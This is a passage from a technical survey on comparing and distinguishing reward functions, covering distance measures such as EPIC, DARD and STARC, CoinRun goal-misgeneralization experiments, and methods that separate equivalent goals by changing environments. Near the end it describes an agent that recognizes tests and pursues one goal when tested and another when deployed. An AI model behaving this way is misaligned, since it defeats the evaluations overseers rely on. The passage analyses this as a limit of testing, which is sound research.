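This example uses the two-route world with the extra "side" action, where long is worth 9, short 8 and side 5. The table uses value-adjusted levelling with the always-long policy. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares, and the distance is half the straight-line distance.

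| Reward function | Levelled rewards for short and side | Normalized | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1, −4 | −0.24, −0.97 | 0 |
| Doubled | −2, −8 | −0.24, −0.97 | 0 |
| Short route raised to 8.5 | −0.5, −4 | −0.12, −0.99 | 0.06 |
| All signs reversed | 1, 4 | 0.24, 0.97 | 1 |

EPIC and DARD instead use the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of canonical rewards. Correlation also ignores scale. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The coverage distribution determines which steps count towards the correlation and how much weight each one has. With equal weight on the three possible steps in the two-room world, the distance between the two reward functions is 0.68 under EPIC and 0.30 under DARD. Their distance under a STARC metric is 0.

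*STARC* proposes two standards for such a distance. Both concern regret, the return lost by relying on the wrong reward function. Suppose the true reward function is R₁, and someone switches from one policy to another that R₂ ranks at least as high.

- A distance is sound if no such switch can lose more than U × the distance × the range of returns under R₁, for some constant U.
- It is complete if some such switch loses at least L × the distance × that range, for some positive constant L.

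The constants may depend on the environment, but they must be the same for all pairs of reward functions. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees low regret, and completeness means that high regret is possible whenever the distance is large.

For example, let R₁ be the original rewards above, and let R₂ be the same rewards with the short route raised to 8.5. A policy that takes the side route one time in eight and the long route otherwise is worth 8.5 under both. The short route is also worth 8.5 under R₂, so someone using R₂ might switch to it, although it is worth only 8 under R₁. The loss of 0.5 is an eighth of the range from 5 to 9, and no permitted switch loses more. An eighth is about twice the distance of 0.06, so U must be at least 2 here. Comparing only optimal policies would not reveal this difference, because R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policy.

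Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics are sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. They therefore do not expect significant improvements on STARC metrics. But their experiments show that the constants can matter a great deal in practice.

They also prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. For example, suppose two couriers each lose one parcel in ten. The first gets 101 for an arrival and −899 for a loss, so sending a parcel has an expected reward of 1. The second gets 99 and −901, so the expected reward is −1. If doing nothing is worth 0, the first courier sends parcels and the second doesn't. But EPIC doesn't remove redistribution, so the large, nearly equal rewards for arrival and loss dominate the correlation, and the distance between the two reward functions is almost zero.

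This is compatible with a guarantee that Gleave and colleagues prove. If D is the EPIC distance between two reward functions, the regret from using the optimal policy for one when the other is true is at most

16K × (size of the true rewards) × D/(1 − γ)

where K is large if the coverage distribution neglects steps that the optimal policies take. For the couriers, the rewards are so large that the limit stays above the actual loss. Skalse and colleagues think it is more relevant to compare the loss with what the agent could have gained or lost, which is why their definitions use the range of returns.

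Gleave and colleagues' guarantee holds under different dynamics, but it can be very loose. With ten states, four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400. If γ = 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, the limit is 64,000 × D. No two returns can differ by more than 20, so the limit is useful only if D is below about 0.0003.

### EPIC against its baselines

In practice EPIC is more useful than this calculation suggests. Gleave and colleagues compared it with two simpler distances of their own. One correlates the returns of whole episodes, and the other searches for the shortest distance between two equivalence classes. In one test, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the centre. A reward given only at the centre and a shaped version of it should be at distance 0. EPIC gave less than 0.001, but the episode method gave 0.56 and the class search gave 0.58. The class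 search took 31 hours, while a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

Another test used a maze in which a point must move around a wall. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions by several methods, measured how far each was from the true reward, and trained new agents on each. In the table below, AIRL is a method that infers rewards from demonstrations. The three middle columns use steps from an agent moving at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two.

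| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return of the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Trained on comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions and separated the two good ones from the two bad ones. The class search was much less stable. With random steps, it put the first AIRL reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the reward trained on comparisons, but only twice as far with the expert's steps. EPIC also separated good from bad rewards in a version of the maze with the wall moved.

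Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward function to defeat these methods. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, far from the goal, where it gives more reward than the goal does. An expert almost never goes there, so the distance computed from the expert's steps is practically zero, even though an agent trained on this reward fails completely. The difference shows up in steps from the mixture, which follows the expert around the wall and then strays. No canonical form can detect a difference between two goals if the recorded steps leave out the place where they differ.

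### DARD on physically possible steps

Wulfe and colleagues tested whether impossible steps distort EPIC's distances. In their first environment, an agent moves to a goal among bouncing balls. In the second, Reacher, a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. One reward function they tested is a shaped copy of the true reward on possible steps and random noise on impossible ones. The distances below are measured from the true reward, using steps taken by a randomly moving agent.

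| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Arm: EPIC | Arm: DARD | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Trained on shaped rewards | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Trained on comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

For the arm, EPIC ranks the two learned rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranks them correctly, but its distances differ by only 0.014 between a good reward and one that leads to less than half the return. The order of DARD distances is therefore more informative than their size.

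When Wulfe and colleagues also trained a network on randomly paired states, including impossible pairs, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014 for the balls and 0.027 for the arm. This supports their explanation that the larger distances came from evaluating a network on steps unlike those in its training data.

DARD needs a model of the dynamics, though a learned one worked nearly as well as the true one in most cases. DARD does badly when neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, for example when a robot moves a tiny distance at each step and the reward depends smoothly on its position. Subtracting the average of nearby rewards then leaves little but noise.

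### STARC and regret in random environments

The largest comparison is in *STARC*. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of reward functions, some nearly identical and others unrelated. They tried 223 measures, combining six treatments of the rewards with different norms and distances, and calculated how well each measure correlated with the regret between the optimal policies for the two reward functions. The table leaves out the versions without normalization.

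| Treatment of the rewards | Square-root-of-squares norm throughout | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| Smallest norm, removing only shaping | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.489 |
| Value-adjusted, removing only shaping | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

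Levelling is the best treatment with the usual norm, but its main advantage is reliability. Its correlation is still 0.707 with the worst combination of norms, while EPIC and DARD become almost useless with badly chosen ones. DARD with well-chosen norms does slightly better than levelling with the usual one. Normalization matters even more than the canonical form. Without it, the correlation for levelling drops from 0.856 to 0.146, well below the correlation for rewards that are normalized but otherwise untreated.

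The design favours methods that take the dynamics into account, because each action could lead to only about five of the 32 states and the rewards for impossible steps were random numbers too. The fourth row is, in effect, the divergence-free form with every step counted as possible, so it doesn't test the form's main strength, which is ignoring impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues did not test the full smallest-norm form, because it takes too much computation, and they recommend it for theory instead.

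They also tried levelling on the robot arm, where they had to estimate everything from samples. They got the following distances from the true reward, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart.

| Reward function | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| Shaped copy of the true reward | 0.90 |
| Second, less important target added | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Signs reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the true distance of the shaped copy is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which always adds to the estimate because the calculation sums absolute values. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, but it is a serious problem for pruning, because a search that merged only rewards with an estimated distance near zero would keep this duplicate.

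### When most steps are missing

Data are often much sparser than in these experiments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable steps between cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can take fewer than 400 of them.

They show how missing steps affect EPIC in a world with eight states and γ = 0.5. Every step has a reward of 1 plus random shaping, so the canonical reward for any step should be 0. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times, with new shaping each time. With all steps available, the result was always 0. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

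Their replacement, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), has eight terms:

R(s,a,s') + expected value of [γR(s',A,S₁) − R(s,A,S₂) − γR(S₃,A,S₄) + γ²R(S₁,A,S₅) − γR(S₂,A,S₆) + γR(S₃,A,S₆) − γ²R(S₄,A,S₅)]

S₁ stands for states that follow s', and S₂ for states that follow s. S₃ covers all the starting states in the data, and S₄ the states that follow them. The first four terms resemble EPIC but mostly use steps that occur in the data. They do not cancel all of the potential, so the other four terms cancel the rest using states one step later, S₅ (after S₁) and S₆ (after S₂). The last two terms can still require steps missing from the data, but the data usually contain some of the steps they need.

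Nyanhongo and colleagues report that SRRD beats EPIC and DARD on sparse data in tasks ranging from grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. In one application, they inferred rewards from the behaviour of several agents, and SRRD was better at recognising which rewards came from the same agent.

They leave value-adjusted levelling aside because it requires computing the value of a policy, which they say can take about as much computation as finding a good policy. Skalse and colleagues, however, say that STARC metrics take little computation. The disagreement is partly about scale. The value of a fixed policy is quick to compute in a small environment, but a large one requires training a network for each reward function, so a search with thousands of candidates would require training thousands of networks.

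### Making learned rewards easier to read

A canonical form can also help a person to understand a learned reward. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for the shaped copy that is easiest to read. They try two measures of simplicity, each of which they minimise by adjusting the potential:

- sparsity: the average size of the rewards, so that most of them are close to zero
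- smoothness: the average change in reward from one step to the next

They first took simple rewards on a ten-by-ten grid, such as 1 for reaching a corner, and disguised them with shaping. Minimising either measure recovered a reward close to the original, even when the shaping was random.

Rewards learned from data were harder to simplify. On the grid, a reward learned from comparisons still looked very noisy after shaping, though the goal tended to be more visible. A reward learned by AIRL was further from the true reward, and no shaping could remove the difference. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the learned rewards became noticeably simpler, especially if the training signal had also been shaped. Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise probably reflects the network's real errors, since shaping alone could not have produced it. The evidence consists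 of heat maps and curves, so how much these plots help a reader is partly a matter of judgement.

The simplest reward function in the class may also suggest the wrong goal. In the two-route world, two of the sparsest are −1 for the short route with 0 elsewhere, and 1 for going to B with 0 elsewhere. The first suggests that the agent dislikes the short route and the second that it likes B, but the original agent gets its rewards at the exit. Because the two are equally sparse, sparsity doesn't define a canonical form without a tie-breaking rule.

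### Choosing a form for merging goals

*STARC*'s distances depend on the dynamics, so a distance of zero in one environment does not guarantee a distance of zero in another, as the example of the three couriers shows. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can use the dynamics of the environment where the agent will act. This works if someone knows those dynamics when the search merges goals.

| Form | What it removes | Good for |
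|---|---|---|
| EPIC | shaping | written goals, when any step might become possible |
| DARD | shaping | ranking learned rewards, when the dynamics will stay the same |
| Value-adjusted levelling | shaping, redistribution | predicting regret in one known environment |
| Smallest norm in *STARC* | shaping, redistribution | proofs and very small environments |
| Divergence-free | shaping | exact merging, when probabilities may change but no new steps will appear |
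| SRRD | shaping | comparing rewards from sparse data |

All of these formulas contain γ, so none of them is safe for merging if the discount factor might change.

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers reward distances particularly suitable for evaluation when data with true rewards are available, because they don't require training a policy. An observer who infers goals from behaviour has no true reward and can only compare the candidates with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, arguing that a large group is more likely to be right. That argument is weaker if all the data come from one environment, since different methods can then share the same ambiguity.

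Grouping by distance also requires a tolerance, and closeness within a tolerance is not an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of 0.05, goals A and B can be 0.04 apart, and B and C 0.04 apart, while A and C are 0.08 apart. Whether the search merges all three then depends on which one it finds first.

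## Experiments that separate equivalent goals by changing the environment

If all the data come from one environment, no formula can separate goals that differ only in other environments. To separate them, researchers have to change the environment and observe the agent again. A well-known set of experiments shows what happened when agents first encountered such a change after training.

### The CoinRun agents

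CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels. An agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the tests, they moved it to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, which earned no reward.

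An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so a success rate means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports both. A newly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid lava and monsters.

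These agents were small networks trained on one game, and they are old by the standards of AI, so their failure rates say little about current systems. The experiments are still useful because the competing goals are so simple. Langosco and colleagues also separated other pairs:

- Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the colour rather than the shape.
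- Agents trained to open chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. They usually collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

A few training levels that separate the goals can change which one an agent learns. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins everywhere. A maze task needed more variety, because agents kept using the top right corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear in training was quite large.

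*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and the coin is away from the wall in 2% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the wall loses at most 1 in each of those levels, and so at most 0.02 on average. If training only gets within 0.03 of the best possible average return, it may well produce this agent. In a world where the coin is always away from the wall, the same agent can lose more than 0.5 on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, so it is compatible with the large improvement at 2%.

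Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels, looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the coin then gets more and more levels with the coin away from the wall. They prove that an agent within 0.03 of the best result against a perfect adversary loses at most 0.03 in any mixture of the available levels. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on random levels but did not always prevent the failure.

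### Two tests for four goals

Training on revealing levels changes the agent. An observer can also use these levels to test which goal a finished agent has.

In the coin-and-wall game, four goals fit a record in which the coin always lies at the end wall: c ("touches the coin"), w ("is at the end wall"), c AND w, and c OR w. The table shows what an agent that satisfies each goal as soon as possible would do in three new levels.

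| Level | c | w | c AND w | c OR w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin halfway, wall at the end | goes to the coin | goes to the wall | cannot succeed | goes to the coin |
| Coin, but no wall | goes to the coin | cannot succeed | cannot succeed | goes to the coin |
| Wall, but no coin | cannot succeed | goes to the wall | cannot succeed | goes to the wall |

The level in the top row, the CoinRun test, separates c from w but not c from c OR w, because the coin is nearer than the wall. The other two levels together separate all four goals. No single yes-or-no test could do this, since it can only divide the goals into two groups. Separating n goals takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no tests. If each pair of goals has a test that separates it, n − 1 tests are always enough, because each useful test creates at least one new group.

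An agent that cannot succeed might do anything, including wander into the coin. The observer therefore has to run each test many times and compare the results with a baseline, as in the 55.50% above.

The tests can only distinguish between goals on the list. The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits w, but it also fits "move right", which this small grammar cannot express. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two, and the results favoured "move right".

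### Why a second environment helps

When rewards are real numbers, the observer can't list the candidate reward functions and test them in pairs, but a second environment can rule out infinitely many of them at once.

Take the softmax agent in the two-route world with β = 1, and let x be the reward for the short route, y for going to B, and z for leaving B. At γ = 0.9, the agent's choices show that the long route is better by 1. Now suppose the observer can also watch the same agent at γ = 0.5, where the short route is better by 3. The two observations give

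- y + 0.9z − x = 1
- y + 0.5z − x = −3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4z = 4, so z = 10. The observer now knows that this agent cares about leaving B. The shaped rewards 8, 9 and 0 satisfy the first equation but not the second.

The equations also give y = x − 8, but they don't determine x. Adding the same number to x and y has no effect on behaviour at either discount factor, because the agent chooses at A only once. To detect this change, the observer needs an environment where the agent can return to A.

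Suppose that leaving B leads back to A instead of to the exit, that γ is still 0.5, and that rewards depend only on the state and the action. The agent can then take the short route when it returns to A, so with the original rewards the long route is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 7, which is 1 less than the short route. If x and y were both 2 higher, the long route would be worth 9.5 and the short route 10, a gap of 0.5. The observer can therefore infer from the gap of 1 that x = 8, and has now recovered all three rewards.

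Cao and colleagues give the general condition for maximum-entropy agents. With S states and A actions, the reward table has S × A entries, but the policy supplies only S × (A − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves one unknown per state, which corresponds to the free choice of a potential. A second environment adds a second set of equations for the same rewards.

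A change to the reward is hidden in both environments if it can be written in two ways:

u(s) − γ₁ × the expected u(s') in environment 1 = w(s) − γ₂ × the expected w(s') in environment 2

for every state and action, with some functions u and w of states. Constant functions always solve this. If every solution has a constant u or a constant w, Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing, and the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The discount factors, the dynamics or both may differ.

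A computer can check this condition, since it is a system of S × A linear equations in 2S unknowns. The condition fails in the two-route world at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, because u and w can both be 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. That solution is the change to x and y that we could not detect from the first two observations.

The second environment can also show that an assumption is wrong. If no single reward function explains both policies, either the agent's reward changed between the environments, or the observer has the wrong model of the dynamics or of how the agent chooses.

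### How different the environments must be

The condition of Cao and colleagues gives a yes or no answer, but the observer never knows the gaps exactly. In the two-route world, the observer estimates z by dividing the difference between the two observed gaps by the difference between the two discount factors. With exact gaps, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 would reveal z, and so would 0.9 and 0.89. But if each gap may be wrong by up to 0.05, the estimate of z may be wrong by up to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 with the first pair and 0.1/0.01 = 10 with the second. The true value of z is 10, so the second pair is of little use.

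Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarize two later results. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) also showed that sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant, if the observer knows the expert's policies exactly. For rewards learned from demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) use the angles between two environments' sets of hidden changes to measure how much the environments differ.

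In the two-route world, the hidden changes at each discount factor form a plane in the space of x, y and z. The planes for 0.9 and 0.5 meet at an angle of about 13 degrees, and those for 0.9 and 0.89 at about 0.3 degrees. When the angle is tiny, a change that is hidden in one environment is nearly hidden in the other. An error in that direction has little effect on behaviour in either environment, but may have a large effect in a third.

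A deadline can replace a second environment. An agent at A with one step left has no time to leave B, so the long route is worth only y. That is 8 less than the short route, whereas with more time the long route is worth 1 more. The difference of 9 equals 0.9z, so again z = 10. Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment with a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the final reward is known, and the agent's actions give it enough control over how long it spends in each state.

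*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the reward never changes. Its algorithm finds a reward function that explains the policy and changes as few times as possible. This is useful if nobody can alter the environment, but the answer may be wrong if the agent's goals change often.

Some environments also make it hard to identify a reward that depends only on the state. An agent that must move one square up, down or sideways at each step on a chessboard always alternates between white and black squares. Raising the reward by c on white squares and lowering it by c/γ on black ones therefore does not affect its behaviour, because the changes cancel from one step to the next. Letting the agent stay where it is would expose the difference.

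### Choosing the tasks

An observer who can choose the environments may need only a few to tell equivalent goals apart. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person whose private reward for each state lies between −1 and 1. An experimenter can add known rewards and see what the person does.

In every state of the test environment, the person can either stay there forever or go to a reference state with reward 0. Suppose one state is privately worth 0.3 to the person.

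1. With no added reward, the person stays, so the state is worth at least 0.
2. With an added reward of −0.5, the person leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5.
3. With an added reward of −0.25, the person stays, so it is worth at least 0.25.

Each task halves the remaining range. After ten tasks the midpoint is within 0.001 of the true value. The experimenter can do this for all states at once, with a different added reward in each, so the number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states.

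Although this person never makes a mistake, the experimenter finds out how much each state is worth to them by changing what they must give up to stay there. A series of offers for a house can similarly show how much it is worth to its owner.

Amin and colleagues also study what happens when the experimenter has no control over the tasks. A machine acts on the person's behalf and gets a demonstration whenever its policy is worse than the best one by more than ε. It keeps a region of possible rewards, acts on the reward at the centre, and cuts off part of the region after each mistake. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most

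2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes, however many tasks it faces. For ten rewards and ε = 0.1, this is about 1,065. They also prove that some sequences of tasks force any method to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × ln(1/ε).

The machine may never learn the true reward. If every task is the same, one demonstration is enough to prevent further mistakes, and all the remaining candidate rewards can stay merged. The machine has to separate two candidates only when it faces a task where confusing them would make its behaviour significantly worse. These results are theorems, and the paper contains no experiments.

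### Active choice of dynamics

Villin and colleagues study an observer who can choose from a fixed list of environments, but each demonstration takes effort to collect. For example, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

Their method measures how strongly the expert's policy in each environment would respond to a small change in the reward. If the response to some change is zero, that change is hidden there. The method keeps a running total of this information for every direction of reward. After a warm-up in which it tries the environments in turn, it repeats three steps:

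1. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far.
2. Find the environment that would add the most information in directions where the total is still low.
3. Ask for a demonstration there.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the loss from using the learned reward in any listed environment falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are listed. In an unlisted environment, changes that are hidden in every listed environment may cause a further loss that never shrinks.

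They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each list had ten environments, and the expert gave 100 demonstrations in total. In one kind of list, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the other, some environments were much more unusual than the rest. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

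| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Expert's actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the improvement comes from using several environments, and their order hardly matters. Active choice helps much more on the uneven list, where it mostly picks environments that are either informative about many others or unlike any of them. As expected, active choice gave no advantage in a further test with ten equivalent environments.

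A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. Here, learned rewards transferred better than copied behaviour only when the data came from several environments, even though people often infer rewards because they expect them to transfer better.

The largest saving came in a task with 100 mazes. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as trying the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same to it. An environment can therefore be a good test even if the agent cannot succeed in it. (The version that did best in these tests is not the one with the proof, which requires a warm-up.)

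### Teaching across several environments

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the true reward and wants a learner to infer it. They prove that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the learner with a wrong reward.

The coin-and-wall game illustrates the proof. Suppose a goal gives *a* points for the coin and *b* points for the wall. If the coin always lies at the wall, every path earns both or neither, so only the sum *a* + *b* matters, and the pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (100, −90) are indistinguishable. A level with the coin elsewhere separates them, because a path that reaches the coin but not the wall scores 10, 0 and 100 respectively. In general, if paths in a second environment differ in a way that no combination of differences in the first can reproduce, some wrong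 reward fits all the feedback from the first environment but not all the feedback from the second.

To see how much the layout matters, Larian and colleagues examined 200 grids, each with six cells of two kinds. For each grid, they worked out which rewards fit every optimal demonstration. The range of these rewards was narrow for some layouts and large for others. More demonstrations could not have narrowed it, because the calculation already used all the optimal ones.

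Their teaching method first lists every inequality on the rewards that feedback in any training environment could provide. It picks the environment that supplies the most inequalities, then the one that adds the most new ones, and so on until it has covered the list. It then picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way. They tried the method on two kinds of grid world, with 50 environments of each kind, ten of which they kept for testing. In the simpler kind, the learner's reward led to no loss in the test environments. In the other, which contained lava, the loss was close to zero. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left a larger loss in both.

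With demonstrations as feedback, the method used an average of 4.3 environments in the simpler worlds and 5.5 in those with lava, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random feedback. The number of environments therefore doesn't explain the difference. But the method chose both the environments and the feedback within them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each choice contributed. The teacher also knew the right answer when it chose the tests, an advantage that an observer lacks.

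### Distinguishing inputs and characterizing examples

In program synthesis, a distinguishing input plays the role of a revealing environment, because two surviving programs give different outputs on it. For example, the system can choose between x·x and x·x + (x−2)(x−3)(x−4) by querying the user for the correct output on 5.

When more than two candidates remain, a good input splits their total probability as evenly as possible. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay choose histories to compare in a similar way when they infer reward machines. In the coin-and-wall game, if the four goals are equally probable, a coin away from the wall is an ideal test because two goals give "yes" and two give "no".

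A finite set of tests that singles out one goal would be useful. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) investigates when this is possible for linear temporal logic. A set of labelled examples characterizes a formula if every formula in the grammar that fits the examples is equivalent to it.

Take the goal "coffee now, and coffee at the next step", in a grammar with coffee, mail, "and" and "next". Three records characterize it:

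- coffee, coffee: yes
- nothing, coffee: no
- coffee, nothing: no

If the grammar also has "or", the three records are no longer enough. The goal "coffee now and coffee next, or mail now" fits them too, because none of them contains mail.

Adding a record with mail would fix that case, but for some other goals no finite set of examples is enough. Suppose the goal is "eventually coffee" and the longest test record has 50 steps. The goal "coffee within 50 steps" gives the same result on every test. A longer record in which coffee first arrives after step 50 would rule that goal out, but a goal with a higher limit, such as "coffee within 1,000 steps", would still fit.

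ten Cate and colleagues work out exactly which sets of operators avoid this problem when all records are finite. There are six maximal sets, all quite limited. One has "later", "next" and "and", while another has "eventually" and "or". No grammar that contains "until", or both "and" and "or", is among them. So for most temporal grammars, some goals will always have rivals that no finite set of tests can eliminate.

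A limit on formula size removes this difficulty, because only finitely many formulas are then left and one test for each pair is enough. This is a real assumption about the agent, however, and not just a convenience for the search. ten Cate and colleagues offer another way out, which is to use patterns that each stand for infinitely many records. For example, two patterns characterize "eventually, coin and wall together" among all temporal formulas about the coin and the wall:

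- anything, then a moment with both coin and wall, then anything: always yes
- any number of moments, none with both: always no

Together, these patterns cover every possible record. Someone who already knows the goal can use them to describe it compactly, but an observer could not run them as experiments.

### When to split a class

Two goals in a merged class need separating only if they would lead to different actions in a situation that may occur. Otherwise, separating them uses computing time, and perhaps a demonstration, without affecting any decision.

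The observer can apply this rule by working out under which conditions the members of a class still produce the same behaviour. Suppose each of the three couriers can do another job worth 8.5.

| Courier | Sends parcels if the loss rate is |
|---|---|
| Wants parcels to arrive (10 for arrival) | below 15% |
| Likes sending parcels (9 either way) | anything |
| Hopes they get lost (90 for a loss) | above about 9.4% |

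All three send parcels when the loss rate is between 9.4% and 15%. Someone who is sure the rate will stay in this range can keep them merged when predicting this choice. The original rewards in the two-route world and the version shaped by Φ(B) = 10 both favour the long route when γ is above 0.8. A search can store such a range with each merged class and split the class only when a new environment falls outside the range.

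If a machine has to act on someone's behalf, even a disagreement between the goals may not matter. Suppose γ drops to 0.5 and the machine doesn't know whether the person has the original rewards or the shaped ones.

| Machine's choice | Loss if the original rewards are right | Loss if the shaped rewards are right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1 |
| Long | 3 | 0 |

The short route loses at most 1. If that loss is acceptable, the machine can take the short route and leave the class as it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues include a similar tolerance when they define a distinguishing level. A level counts only if an agent that is optimal for the wrong goal can lose more than a chosen amount C under the right one.

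We can also calculate the test's value from the expected loss it prevents. If the two reward functions are equally probable, the short route has an expected loss of 0.5, which a perfect test would reduce to 0. If there is only a 10% chance that γ will drop, the test is worth 0.05 per journey. That doesn't justify much effort for one journey, but it might for 10,000.

Mistaking one goal for another can be harmless even when the reverse mistake is not. Suppose a level has one coin halfway along and another at the wall, and speed doesn't matter. A machine that pursues "c AND w" still gets a coin for a person who only wants a coin, but a machine that pursues c may stop at the halfway coin when the person wants the one at the wall. In this level, "c AND w" is therefore the safer goal to keep, since satisfying it satisfies all four goals.

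Someone predicting an agent can't take such a compromise action, and must either separate the goals or give each prediction a probability. Separating them requires the discarded members of the class, which may mean searching again with the new data. The hardest part is deciding which situations may occur. Before anyone moved the coin, a CoinRun designer could easily have thought its position would never matter.

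### What simulated tests can miss

Nearly all the measurements above come from small simulated worlds where the experts are computer programs. In the experiments by Villin and colleagues, the largest world has 49 states, the expert follows the maximum-entropy formula exactly, and the observer knows the expert's noise level. They prove that if the expert departs from the formula, the added error is proportional to how far its behaviour is from optimal. Larian and colleagues assume the teacher never makes mistakes and leave noisy human feedback to future work.

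The environments used for the final check often come from the same generator as those used for learning. Larian and colleagues rely on this when they argue that good results in training should carry over. If the generator never produces a level with the coin away from the wall, the final check will not contain one either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their method assumes someone can create levels that separate the goals, and that the reward in those levels is correct. The reward can be wrong in practice, because designers usually think least about the reward in unusual situations.

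A changed environment may also confuse the agent. If it gets stuck or dies, the observer learns about its skills but not its goal. Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent still acts competently. They also found that the part of a CoinRun agent that chooses actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A list of single goals might then contain no correct description of the agent.

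Finally, the agent may be able to tell a simulation from the real world, and its goal may then be one of the "if-else" compromises on Kokotajlo's list. Suppose the grammar contains an atom t, meaning "this is a test". The goals "c" and "c if t, otherwise w" then lead to the same action in every test that the agent recognizes, however many levels the observer tries. Only a test that the agent mistakes for the real situation, or an observation of the agent in the real situation, can separate them.

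## How current systems treat duplicates: rewards written as code and rewards of language models

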